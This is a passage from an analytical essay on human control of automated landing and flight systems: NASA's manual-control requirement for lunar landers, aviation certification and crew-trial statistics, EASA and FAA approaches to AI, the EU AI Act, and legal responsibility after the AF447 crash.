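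In March 2026 NASA's auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), published report IG-26-004 on the two landers. It found that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether SpaceX's approach to landing meets the intent of the manual control requirement. The next milestone is the critical design review, after which design changes become slow and expensive. Without an agreement by then, the auditors warn, the design "may lock in automation as the only available landing method", as quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, or a late redesign may delay the landing. The auditors think this makes SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement. NASA's own tracking shows the risk getting worse. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

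NASA has changed its plans since the auditors' report. In February, it announced that Artemis III would test docking in Earth orbit in 2027 instead of landing. NASA also says Starship will meet Orion in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon. Turner (2026) argues in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that the disagreement remains despite the first change. That seems right, since neither change affects how the crew would control the lander as it descends.

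NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* describes the requirement as one that lets the crew override automated systems during descent. This blurs NASA's separate requirements for overriding software and for steering. A crew with only an abort button could override the automatic landing, but they couldn't fly around a boulder. Four possible designs, none of them necessarily SpaceX's, show where the lines fall:

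| What the crew could do during the descent | How it compares with NASA's requirements |
|---|---|
| Abort and return to orbit | NASA requires this too, but it isn't manual control of the flight path |
| Choose among landing sites that the guidance offers | Not valid as manual control |
| Command the lander's tilt and rate of descent through the main flight control system, as on Apollo | Meets the minimum |
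| Do the same through a separate flight control system | The most robust option |

Moving from the second row to the third requires a joystick and a lander that responds predictably to a person's commands near the ground. The crew also need to see where they are going and to train to control the lander.

### What the Crew Dragon waiver rested on

NASA has waived the requirement for SpaceX before, for the Crew Dragon capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. According to Lega Nerd, SpaceX wanted to rely on touchscreens and NASA asked for a more direct way to fly. They compromised on manual controls built into the touchscreens. A capsule with manual controls can still need a waiver, because NASA's requirement covers all phases of flight and the crew may be able to fly only some of them.

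Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. NASA OIG notes that SpaceX had by then been flying the cargo version since 2012. The cargo flights tested much of what a crew would depend on, including the automatic approach to the station and the return through the atmosphere. They did not test docking, because the original cargo capsule stopped about ten metres from the station and astronauts caught it with a robotic arm. SpaceX had docked a Dragon automatically only once, without a crew, before it carried astronauts.

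Crew Dragon has since made all its dockings with the station autonomously, according to Tribou in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*. This suggests that the waiver was a reasonable risk, although NASA couldn't have known it at the time. Docking is also more forgiving than landing, because a lander a few hundred feet above the Moon can't stop and wait. It has to land or abort before its fuel runs out.

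### Should NASA grant a second waiver?

The best argument for a waiver is that SpaceX is very good at automatic landings. It has landed its Falcon 9 boosters this way hundreds of times. In November 2026 a Starship returned from 14 orbits of the Earth, and two mechanical arms on its launch tower caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that the booster from the same flight lost engine power too early on its way back. Its guidance system determined that it was out of position for a catch and sent it towards the sea instead, as people would want a pilot to do.

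A crew might also struggle to land a Starship by hand. It is 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for the Apollo lander, and the crew ride near the top. They would probably rely mostly on cameras and radar to judge the ground, so they might have little information that the computer lacks. If the lander began to tip after touchdown, they would have almost no time to respond.

The first argument against a waiver is Starship's flight record. The auditors warn that Starship will have flown fewer times in the real environment of a crewed lunar mission than Dragon had flown to the station. The Moon's south pole is also a much harder target than a launch tower in Texas, with slopes of up to 20 degrees and some rocks up to 65 feet across. NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Two uncrewed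 landers from another company, Intuitive Machines, have already tipped over on the Moon.

SpaceX must land a Starship on the Moon without a crew before it lands one with astronauts, but the test will differ from a crewed mission. The contract doesn't require the test lander to carry life support or the crew's elevator, so it won't weigh the same as the crewed lander. It must lift off again but doesn't have to reach orbit. One landing is also very little evidence of safety. NASA's threshold for the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations is about one in 40. SpaceX would need 119 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence, from flights alone, that the risk is below that. NASA will have to rely mostly on analysis and simulation, for manual landings as well, because no astronaut will have landed a Starship on the Moon.

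The earlier formula for supervision helps to weigh these points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew would correct 30% of the automatic system's fatal errors and would ruin one good landing in a thousand:

| Chance that the automatic landing alone kills the crew | Same landing with manual control available |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 590 |

In this example, manual control makes the landing safer until the automatic system's failure rate falls below about one in 300. A waiver is therefore easier to justify after many successful landings than before the first. A tight schedule doesn't change these probabilities, so it isn't a safety argument for a waiver. If astronauts were likely to do more harm than this example assumes, a waiver could be right even for the first landing. NASA can estimate that harm in a simulator before it decides.

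A crew can do little in the last two seconds of a landing except disturb the touchdown, as with an aeroplane's flare. With a minute of fuel left, though, they may well notice that the chosen spot looks wrong and steer to a better one. On present evidence, NASA has good reason to require that the first crews be able to steer to a site they choose, but less reason to require that they be able to control the final touchdown. SpaceX could also make a ruined landing less likely by adding a run-time monitor that blocks any command that would tip the lander.

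NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* confirms that NASA has no means of reaching astronauts in trouble on the lunar surface. This strengthens the case for keeping some manual control.

Under Bayt's rules, SpaceX can get a waiver only if the head of NASA's exploration programmes endorses it and the heads of safety, engineering and health and the director of the Johnson Space Center all agree. The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA accepted.

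### What manual control did for Starliner

A 2024 test flight has become evidence for both sides of the debate over human control. On 6 June, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were approaching the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule when several of its thrusters stopped working. Tribou writes that manual control helped the astronauts counter the failed thrusters. When NASA announced the results of its investigation, it stressed that the spacecraft lost manoeuvrability and regained control before docking. It put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, although nobody was hurt.

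Starliner's software shut down five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module because they weren't performing properly. Wilmore took over and held the capsule steady near the station with the remaining thrusters, but he later told the news site Ars Technica that at one point he could no longer control its movement in every direction. Controllers in Houston then asked him to take his hands off the controls while they reset the failed thrusters. Most of them worked again, and Starliner docked automatically.

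Manual control let a skilled pilot respond to an unfamiliar situation on Starliner and may have given controllers more time. It couldn't make up for the lost thrust, because the pilot and the computer commanded the same thrusters and lost the same directions of movement when those thrusters stopped. Controllers on the ground restored control by switching thrusters back on after the software had rejected them. If the radio had failed too, the crew would have needed to do this themselves. The flight is therefore at least as strong a case for NASA's requirements for overriding software and operating without help from Earth as it is for manual control.

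NASA later sent Starliner home empty and under automatic control. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025 on a Crew Dragon, which had the waiver. NASA evidently had more confidence in a capsule with reliable thrusters and limited manual control than in a piloted one whose thrusters were in doubt.

NASA should therefore ask which failures a manual mode could help with on the Starship lander. It could help if the guidance picked a bad site or a navigation sensor failed, but it would be useless if an engine stopped, unless the remaining engines could still lift the lander.

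### Piloting trials on Artemis II

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the Orion capsule's first crewed flight. Computers flew most of the mission, but on the first day the crew tested the manual controls by flying Orion near their rocket's upper stage, which stood in for another spacecraft. They didn't dock because the upper stage had no docking port.

Later in the mission, the crew spent 41 minutes comparing two thruster modes. According to NASA's plan for the flight, one controls six degrees of freedom and the other controls three. Three of the six are rotations (pitching the nose up or down, turning it left or right, and rolling), and the other three are movements forwards or backwards, sideways, and up or down. A pilot who is docking needs to control all six, because the two craft have to line up and also meet. A pilot who is only pointing an antenna at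 the Earth can manage with rotations, and can accept the thrusters pushing the capsule slightly off its path while it turns.

The trials show that a crew could steer a working Orion in both modes. Test pilots judge separately whether a crew can do so precisely and without great effort, by rating how the craft handles. NASA requires the best of three handling levels for a spacecraft with no failures, but may accept the second after thrusters or other equipment have failed. This makes results with failed thrusters at least as important as those from a fully working capsule, and a crew can practise such failures safely in a simulator. Artemis II also can't settle the argument over the lander, because a pilot coasting through space can stop and think.

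### Control from a distance

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance limits how quickly controllers can respond. The shortest response time is the time for a signal to reach Earth plus the time for a command to travel back:

| Location of the spacecraft | Distance from Earth | One-way signal time | Shortest response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
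| Mars at its closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |

These figures don't include the time a controller needs to think, and relay equipment adds further delay. Even the Moon is too far away for a controller on Earth to fly a landing by hand. A lander descending at 10 metres per second falls 26 metres before the first correction can reach it. But a 2.6-second delay is short enough for controllers to give advice, or to order an abort while the lander is still high.

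Controllers on Earth are effectively off the loop during a Mars landing. When NASA's uncrewed Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent lasted about seven. By the time controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for over four minutes. Even when Mars is at its closest, a signal takes about three minutes each way, so an instant response to the start of the descent would arrive only in the last minute.

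People still controlled a good deal of that landing. They had chosen the landing area, mapped its hazards and decided how the software should weigh them. The rover compared pictures from its camera with the map and picked a safe spot by itself. This may be enough human control for a robot, because nobody dies if it crashes.

A Mars lander carrying astronauts could have someone in or on the loop, but its designers couldn't rely on that person. After months of weightlessness, the crew might be dizzy or weak when the lander started to brake. Bayt requires that a craft leaving the Moon be able to complete its ascent without help from the crew or Earth, because the crew may react too slowly or the forces may briefly incapacitate them. The crew can still override the automation. NASA's software handbook also advises designers to consider an absent or incapacitated crew when planning functions that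 keep people alive. The same arrangement would suit a Mars landing, with software that can land the craft alone and astronauts who can redirect it if they are able to.

NASA's requirements for nearer missions already divide authority differently for each phase:

| Phase | Vehicle | Crew | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Must start an abort by itself if it detects an impending catastrophe | Can also start an abort | Can also start an abort |
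| Uncrewed craft approaching a crewed one | Flies the approach | Can at least order it to hold, continue or back away | Can intervene where that would prevent a catastrophe |
| Descent to the Moon | Can fly the descent automatically | Can steer, and can abort without help from Earth | Advises, and can intervene where that would prevent a catastrophe |
| Ascent from the Moon | Must be able to finish the ascent alone once it has begun | Can override | Must not be essential |

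During launch, the crew, ground controllers and the automatic system can each start the same abort, because an exploding rocket leaves no time to ask permission and the crew and controllers may have data that the automatic system lacks. Any of the three could also abort a good launch by mistake. NASA accepts that risk because the crew would usually survive an unnecessary abort but not a missed one.

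Farther from Earth, the role of ground controllers shifts from controlling the spacecraft to preparing it and its crew. They can still help with a slow leak or a medical problem that develops over days, but they can't answer a question in the middle of a landing. On the first Apollo landing, the crew learned within about half a minute that they could ignore the computer's alarms. On Mars, the answer would take at least six minutes, and by then the lander would be almost on the ground. The crew's training or the software would have to include that knowledge before launch.

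## Testing whether the arrangement works

A manufacturer's claim that pilots control its automatic landing system depends on two others: that the system almost never fails dangerously by itself, and that the pilots will correct it when it does. An assessor needs different evidence for each. Engineers can calculate much of a machine's reliability from its parts, but they have to watch crews to find out how pilots respond to a failure.

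### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

US and European rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this in their guidance as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of pitch, whatever the cause. The rules also prohibit any single failure from producing a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is.

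The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with system failures causing roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, so they set the target for each at one per billion flight hours.

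The target doesn't cover the pilots' own errors either. European guidance says that calculating the probability of a crew error isn't feasible. If pilots can recognise a failure and correcting it doesn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume in its calculation that they will always correct it. In the earlier formula for supervision, this sets *r*, the chance of a successful correction, to 1. The MCAS crashes show how much can depend on that assumption.

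Testing alone can't show that a machine meets the target. If a failure has probability p in each hour, the chance of flying n hours without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need so many failure-free hours that a system failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours takes about three billion hours of flying without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years to do this. The A330 and A340 fleets had flown about a hundredth as many hours when the Qantas 72 upset exposed a flaw in their software.

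Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 300,000 hours of testing without a failure could support. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the target. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that stops both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times worse than the target. Assessors should therefore examine the assumption of independence more closely than the arithmetic.

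Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate the way they do for hardware. Instead, they break each requirement down into smaller ones, trace these to the code, and test that the code meets them. The checks are stricter when the possible failure is more serious.

### Components that learn from examples

This method works less well for software that learns. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that breaking requirements into smaller ones may not fully describe such a system's behaviour. An engineer can require a neural network to detect any vehicle on the runway, but can't write a complete set of smaller requirements for how a truck looks in rain at dusk, so the training images have to supply that information. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations,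 and how the network handles new examples.

Tests on pictures have the same statistical limit as flight hours. If a network finds the truck in all 3,000 test pictures, it could still miss one truck in a thousand. That figure holds only if the pictures resemble what the aircraft will encounter. A run-time monitor can limit the harm from a wrong output, but only if it has another way to detect the truck.

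*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft guidance, explains that the agency wants developers to set precise operating limits and then show that the system works within them. This partly replaces tracing each output to a requirement, which makes the limits more important. An assessor should therefore ask how the system or the crew would know that the aircraft had crossed one.

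### Putting crews to the test

Suppose the manufacturer says that if a faulty receiver makes the landing system steer the aircraft away from the runway's centreline, pilots will notice the drift and abandon the approach. To test this, researchers could invite airline crews to fly a series of approaches in a simulator. Most would go normally, but on one the receiver would fail without warning. The crews would have agreed beforehand to unexpected events, but wouldn't know what they would be or when they would happen.

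After the first failure, a crew will be looking out for another, so researchers can fully surprise each crew only once. This makes good trials expensive. Researchers can still use the later flights to compare displays or procedures, as long as they don't present those results as responses to a surprise.

They should record several measures:

| Measure | What to record in the receiver trial |
|---|---|
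| Detection | When a pilot first mentions the drift or responds to it |
| Diagnosis | What the crew think has failed, and whether they are right |
| Time | How long the crew take to start a safe climb, compared with the time available |
| Wrong interventions | How often crews abandon approaches on which the system is working |
| Workload | The pilots' own ratings, and whether they neglect other tasks |
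| Handling | How precisely and easily the pilots can fly the aircraft after taking over |

Diagnosis should be measured separately from recovery because a crew can recover for the wrong reason. Pilots who abandon the approach because they suspect a gust are safe for the moment, but may trust the same faulty receiver on the next attempt.

For handling, test pilots use a scale that Cooper and Harper published in 1969. The pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three questions:

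1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it scores 10, the worst rating.
2. Can the pilot perform the task adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, it scores 7 to 9.
3. Is it satisfactory without improvement? If not, it scores 4 to 6. If so, it scores 1 to 3.

A good score shows that a pilot who has taken over can fly the aircraft well, but not that the pilot would have noticed the need to take over.

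The simulator must also match the cockpit that crews will use. NASA's *GNC Perspectives on Piloted Spacecraft* (2016) describes an analysis of a fatal 1967 crash of the X-15, an experimental rocket plane. Small changes over time had left all three X-15s with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. On the day of the crash, a further modification for a scientific experiment left a critical instrument with no indication of its mode. The analysts concluded that the resulting workload and confusion were a primary contributing factor. Trials in one of the other X-15s could have missed this problem.

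The crews also need to be realistic, with a normal range of experience and the training that airlines will actually provide. If the arrangement relies on a ground supervisor, that person should take part while supervising their usual number of aircraft.

### What twenty successful crews can show

Suppose 20 crews face the failed receiver and all of them recover. If the true recovery rate is q, the chance of this result is q²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives:

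q = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

At 95% confidence, the trial therefore shows only that at least about 86% of such crews would recover. One crew in seven might still crash. Other results give these lower limits:

| Crews that recovered | Lowest plausible recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

If the receiver fails dangerously once in ten million hours and crews correct 86% of these failures, the remaining risk is about 14 times the one-in-a-billion target. To meet the target, crews would have to correct 99% of these failures, which the manufacturer could demonstrate only with 299 successful crews in a row. Adding a second receiver that detects the fault may be cheaper than running that trial.

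Small trials are much better at exposing bad designs than at confirming good ones. If only half of all crews would recover, a trial with five crews has a 97% chance of including at least one that fails to recover. Manufacturers should therefore run small trials early, while they can still change the displays or the alarms.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers could also ask people whether they feel in control. In their experiment with the motorcyclist, George and colleagues compared drivers' answers with what the drivers did. Each driver took eight automated trips, all shorter than two minutes, while the researchers measured behaviour such as reaction time and steering force. After each trip, drivers rated statements about their experience, including whether they had sufficient control and felt responsible.

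Drivers reacted sooner and kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist when they steered together with the automation than when control passed back and forth.

The ratings were much harder to predict from behaviour. The researchers expected 15 links between the two but confirmed only the one already mentioned, between fighting over the wheel and feeling misunderstood. Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make drivers feel they are doing more. With 15 tests, this result could also be due to chance. The statistical evidence for the confirmed link is much stronger.

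Some drivers also felt that the car understood them, although it followed a fixed path and couldn't adapt to their intentions. An assessor therefore shouldn't accept a sense of control as proof of control. Crews' ratings of their own control are still useful when they don't match performance, because crews who feel fully in control but miss half the failures probably won't ask for help when they need it.

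To use this method in aircraft, researchers would have to change several things:

- Failures should be rare and varied. The drivers met one on every automated trip.
- Sessions should be long enough for attention to fade, with qualified pilots working in their normal crews.
- Pilots should have to diagnose the fault. The drivers only had to see the motorcyclist and steer away, at a speed that the computer held constant.
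- Researchers should measure workload and awareness of the situation, which George and colleagues left out to keep the questionnaires short.
- They should also assess the people who set the operating limits, because the driving study covered only the driver.

### Europe's levels of artificial intelligence

EASA classifies artificial intelligence by how people and the system share the work. These are its four levels, with invented examples:

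| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Don't interact with it directly | Sorts sensor data in the background |
| 1: assistance | Helps the user to perceive, analyse or decide | Make the decisions | Suggests a diversion airport |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions and carries them out | Oversee it | Starts a diversion that the pilot can cancel |
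| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention during the flight | Supervise remotely or are absent | Diverts and lands an air taxi that has no pilot |

At level 1, the person is in the loop, so a trial should test whether they reject bad suggestions. At level 2, the person is on the loop and must notice a bad decision in time to override it. EASA wants authorities to ask how alerts, explanations, overrides and training will work, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

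*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* divides level 3 into two parts. At level 3A, a remote person steps in when the system alerts them. An assessor has to test the alert as well as the person, because a fault the system doesn't detect triggers no alert. At level 3B, no person is involved during the operation, and a separate *operational oversight system* performs the checks a watchful person would have made. This puts people off the loop, so any human control has to come from limits set in advance.

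The draft guidance would also let manufacturers gather evidence in *shadow operations*, where the system runs alongside a real service. Researchers could compare the system's proposed diversions with the ones pilots chose. However, this comparison can't show how pilots would behave once they relied on the proposals.

If a system makes flying safer overall, EASA may make the required checks one level less strict, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable in principle, but to prove the benefit, the manufacturer needs to know how well crews perform with and without the system.

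### Where the European rules stand

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in aviation, NPA 2025-07. They cover levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and deal with system assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

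EASA (2026) released the separate draft guidance in June 2026 as Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence and invited comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered levels 1 and 2. This one adds level 3, reinforcement learning, and *symbolic* systems, which reason from explicitly stated knowledge.

Neither a concept paper nor a proposed rule is binding. An assessor can use both to prepare questions, but a manufacturer can't yet claim that its system complies with finished European rules for artificial intelligence. Ordinary certification rules, including the one-in-a-billion target, still apply.

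### The FAA's approach and the cockpit rule

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA starts from its existing safety rules, whereas EASA starts from the division of work between people and machines. The FAA wants to introduce artificial intelligence gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes *learned* systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from *learning* systems, which continue to change. A trial of a learned system remains relevant as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same, but a learning system can gradually become one that nobody has tested.

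The FAA also wants engineers not to describe artificial intelligence as if it were a person. If a report calls the software a "crew member", readers may assume it can notice when a colleague is confused or be held responsible for a mistake.

Both authorities have a cockpit rule, numbered 25.1302, that applies whether or not a system learns. The manufacturer must show that qualified, trained crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment. Its main requirements are:

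- Crews must have the controls and information they need, in a clear form that they can use in the time available.
- The equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous where it matters to the operation.
- Crews must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help crews manage the errors that one can reasonably expect them to make.

An autothrottle that stops protecting the minimum speed in one mode without alerting the pilots, as on Asiana flight 214, would be hard to defend under the second requirement. A learned system could also be hard to defend if small changes in its inputs produce very different actions.

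The rule sets no minimum success rate, so the manufacturer and the regulator still have to agree on how much evidence is enough. It covers only equipment that crews use from their seats in the cockpit, so a company that moves the pilot to the ground needs other rules to ensure that the remote controls are equally usable.

### How the EU's AI Act reaches the cockpit

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. For an aircraft in flight, stopping the system safely could only mean switching to another way of flying.

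This article doesn't apply directly to equipment certified under EU aviation law. Article 108 amends that law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules for safety components that use artificial intelligence. The November proposal is EASA's response to those requirements. Until binding aviation rules include them, an assessor can't reject an autopilot solely for breaching Article 14.

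The indirect route leaves level 3B open to argument. According to the blog post, EASA intends its operational oversight system to satisfy Article 14, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". Someone who accepts control through advance limits could say that the designers are those persons. However, Article 14 concerns the period when the system is in use, and a designer whose work ended years earlier can't override anything during a flight. If EASA keeps this approach, it should at least explain who can suspend the whole service when the oversight system starts to fail.

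### What a survey of professionals can establish

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight imagined uses of artificial intelligence. The average rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

In one case, where a system automatically takes over and starts a go-around, the average acceptance was 4.27. A designer can't tell from this average whether the system would prevent accidents. It is also ambiguous as a measure of opinion, because an average near the middle can come from people who are all unsure or from two groups who strongly disagree.

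The survey also found that 171 respondents, or 74%, rejected at least one of the eight cases. This figure can be high without widespread opposition to any one case. If each person had a 16% chance of rejecting any given case, independently of the others, about 75% would reject at least one.

EASA recruited respondents through its artificial intelligence community and online channels. About three quarters worked directly with artificial intelligence, and a similar share had more than ten years' experience. They don't represent all pilots, let alone passengers. The survey closed in January 2024, so opinions may have changed.

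Berlenga's results are more useful for deciding what to test. Respondents gave the lowest rating to a system that replaced air traffic controllers, who could then lose their skills. Respondents were convinced that they couldn't recover the situation manually if the technology failed. Trials can check that belief by testing controllers who have relied on the system for months. Respondents also distrusted a system that monitored a pilot's body for signs of high workload. If pilots dislike such a monitor enough to switch it off, a safety assessment shouldn't rely on it.

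### A checklist for assessors

1. Ask for each claim in a form that a trial could disprove: who corrects which failure, in how many seconds, and how often they succeed.
2. Find every place where the safety calculation assumes a correct human response, and ask for the evidence behind it.
3. Look for causes that could disable supposedly independent parts together, including the machine's sensors and the crew's displays.
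4. Compare a learned component's test data with the conditions in which it will operate.
5. Confirm that crews in the trials didn't know which failure was coming, and that their training and cockpit match those in service.
6. Read the results of the slowest and least successful crews, and calculate the lowest plausible success rate.
7. Count wrong interventions on flights where the system was working.
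8. Name the people who will watch for declining performance after approval, and state what result would make them restrict or suspend the system.
9. Repeat the relevant trials after a change to the software, displays, training or number of aircraft per supervisor.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Several signs suggest that control is merely formal:

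- Nobody can name a failure that the supervisor is supposed to catch.
- The supervisor approves nearly everything, including the bad proposals that testers insert.
- The override works in a demonstration, but nobody has tried it during the failure that would make it necessary.
- The only evidence that people have control is that they say they feel in control.
- The person who would answer for an accident never took part in the trials.
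- Supervisors report problems, but nobody has the authority or the budget to change the system.

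## Assigning responsibility to the people who had control

Trials before approval can show how often a supervisor is likely to miss a failure. After an accident, somebody has to decide who should be held responsible for the missed failure, and in aviation this has traditionally been the captain.

### What remains of the pilot's final authority

Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft and has final authority over it. International rules make the pilot in command responsible whether or not they are handling the controls, so a captain can't avoid blame just because the autopilot was flying.

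This rule assumes that whoever has authority also has control, but software can separate the two. An Airbus captain can divert, order a go-around or refuse to depart, but normally can't exceed the software's bank limit. We can fairly blame the captain for flying into a storm they could have avoided, but not for not making a turn that the software blocked.

At US airlines, people on the ground already share some of this responsibility. A dispatcher, who may handle many flights, is jointly responsible with the captain for planning each one, but the captain alone is in command once the aircraft is flying.

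US rules for small drones give a remote pilot almost the same responsibility and final authority as the pilot of a crewed aircraft, but normally limit that pilot to one drone at a time. A person supervising 20 drones might have final authority over each one without having time to use it. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would instead make the company operating the drones responsible. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version has been under regulatory review since 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it.

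### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine keeps learning in use, sometimes nobody has enough control over it to be blamed for what it does. We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. If the machine changes its own behaviour, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to do either. Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*.

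Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a weapon that, on its own, targets and bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could select the wrong targets, and its commander didn't choose this one. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

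One reply is that people who choose to release a machine they can't fully predict can be held responsible for that choice. An airline that skips maintenance is to blame for the resulting crash even if nobody knew which part would break. Similarly, designers can be held responsible for inadequate tests, operators for using a system beyond its limits, and regulators for approving it on weak evidence.

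This reply works well in aviation, where people have to approve designs and procedures before passengers fly. But if everyone took proper care and something unforeseeable happened, there may be nobody to blame. The law can still make a company compensate the victims without proof of fault.

The software in today's airliners generally doesn't learn in service. Engineers could have predicted what MCAS would do from its code and a false sensor reading. Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases because many people in large organisations each knew or decided only part of what mattered.

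### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human, despite having had little control, absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Flight 447 is one of the examples in her 2019 paper.

The crumple zone can exist even when the nearest human did something wrong, as a road accident shows. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its human supervisor had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little about supervisors' complacency.

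### Finding causes and assigning blame

Under international rules, a safety investigation exists to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators can list anything that contributed, including actions that were reasonable at the time. A court has to decide whether a defendant broke a legal duty and whether the breach caused the harm. To keep safety investigations separate from lawsuits, US law bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence.

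The BEA found in 2012 that flight 447's crew had stalled the aircraft after mishandling a problem with iced-up sensors (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash*, 2026). Airbus and Air France may still be responsible, because poor training or information may have caused the pilots' mistakes.

### The French case over flight 447

In 2019, French investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus over the Rio-Paris crash, but an appeal panel sent it to trial in 2021. In 2023 a criminal court acquitted both companies. It found negligence and held them liable under civil law, but saw no certain causal link between the negligence and the crash. Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but on appeal they sought a conviction, according to Swissinfo's *Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour le crash du Rio-Paris*.

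On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the Paris court of appeal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The judges set out six faults in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Four were Airbus's:

- It didn't program the cockpit's warning display to explain the cause of the failure in the first few seconds, although earlier incidents had already affected all three airspeed probes.
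- It hadn't introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall.
- It rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous". A higher rating would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action or ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to warn airlines about the danger.

Air France had failed to train its pilots adequately for the situation and given too little weight to its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. Its representative told the court that the company could have trained pilots at high altitude but sincerely thought it unnecessary, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*.

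Both courts found negligence, so the outcome depended on causation. The appeal judges treated the pilots' actions as part of a chain of events that the companies' faults had helped to create. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* explains that under French case law, a fault that contributes to a death can support a conviction even if it wasn't the only cause. Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents before the crash.

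The presiding judge said nothing could be held against the pilots. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), a separate report on the verdict, the court did not rule out piloting errors but found the crew poorly equipped for an extremely complex failure. It also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the argument about causation requires, because a company can contribute to a pilot's mistake without being its only cause.

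No individual faced prosecution, and the head of a Brazilian families' association was outraged that no executive had been held accountable, according to AeroXplorer's *After 17 years and two trials a Paris court has finally found*. Under French law, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, but an individual who caused a death indirectly can be convicted only if they deliberately broke a safety rule or committed a serious fault.

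The conviction isn't final. Both companies have said they will challenge it in the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus says it wants a review of the legal questions and points to the earlier decisions in its favour.

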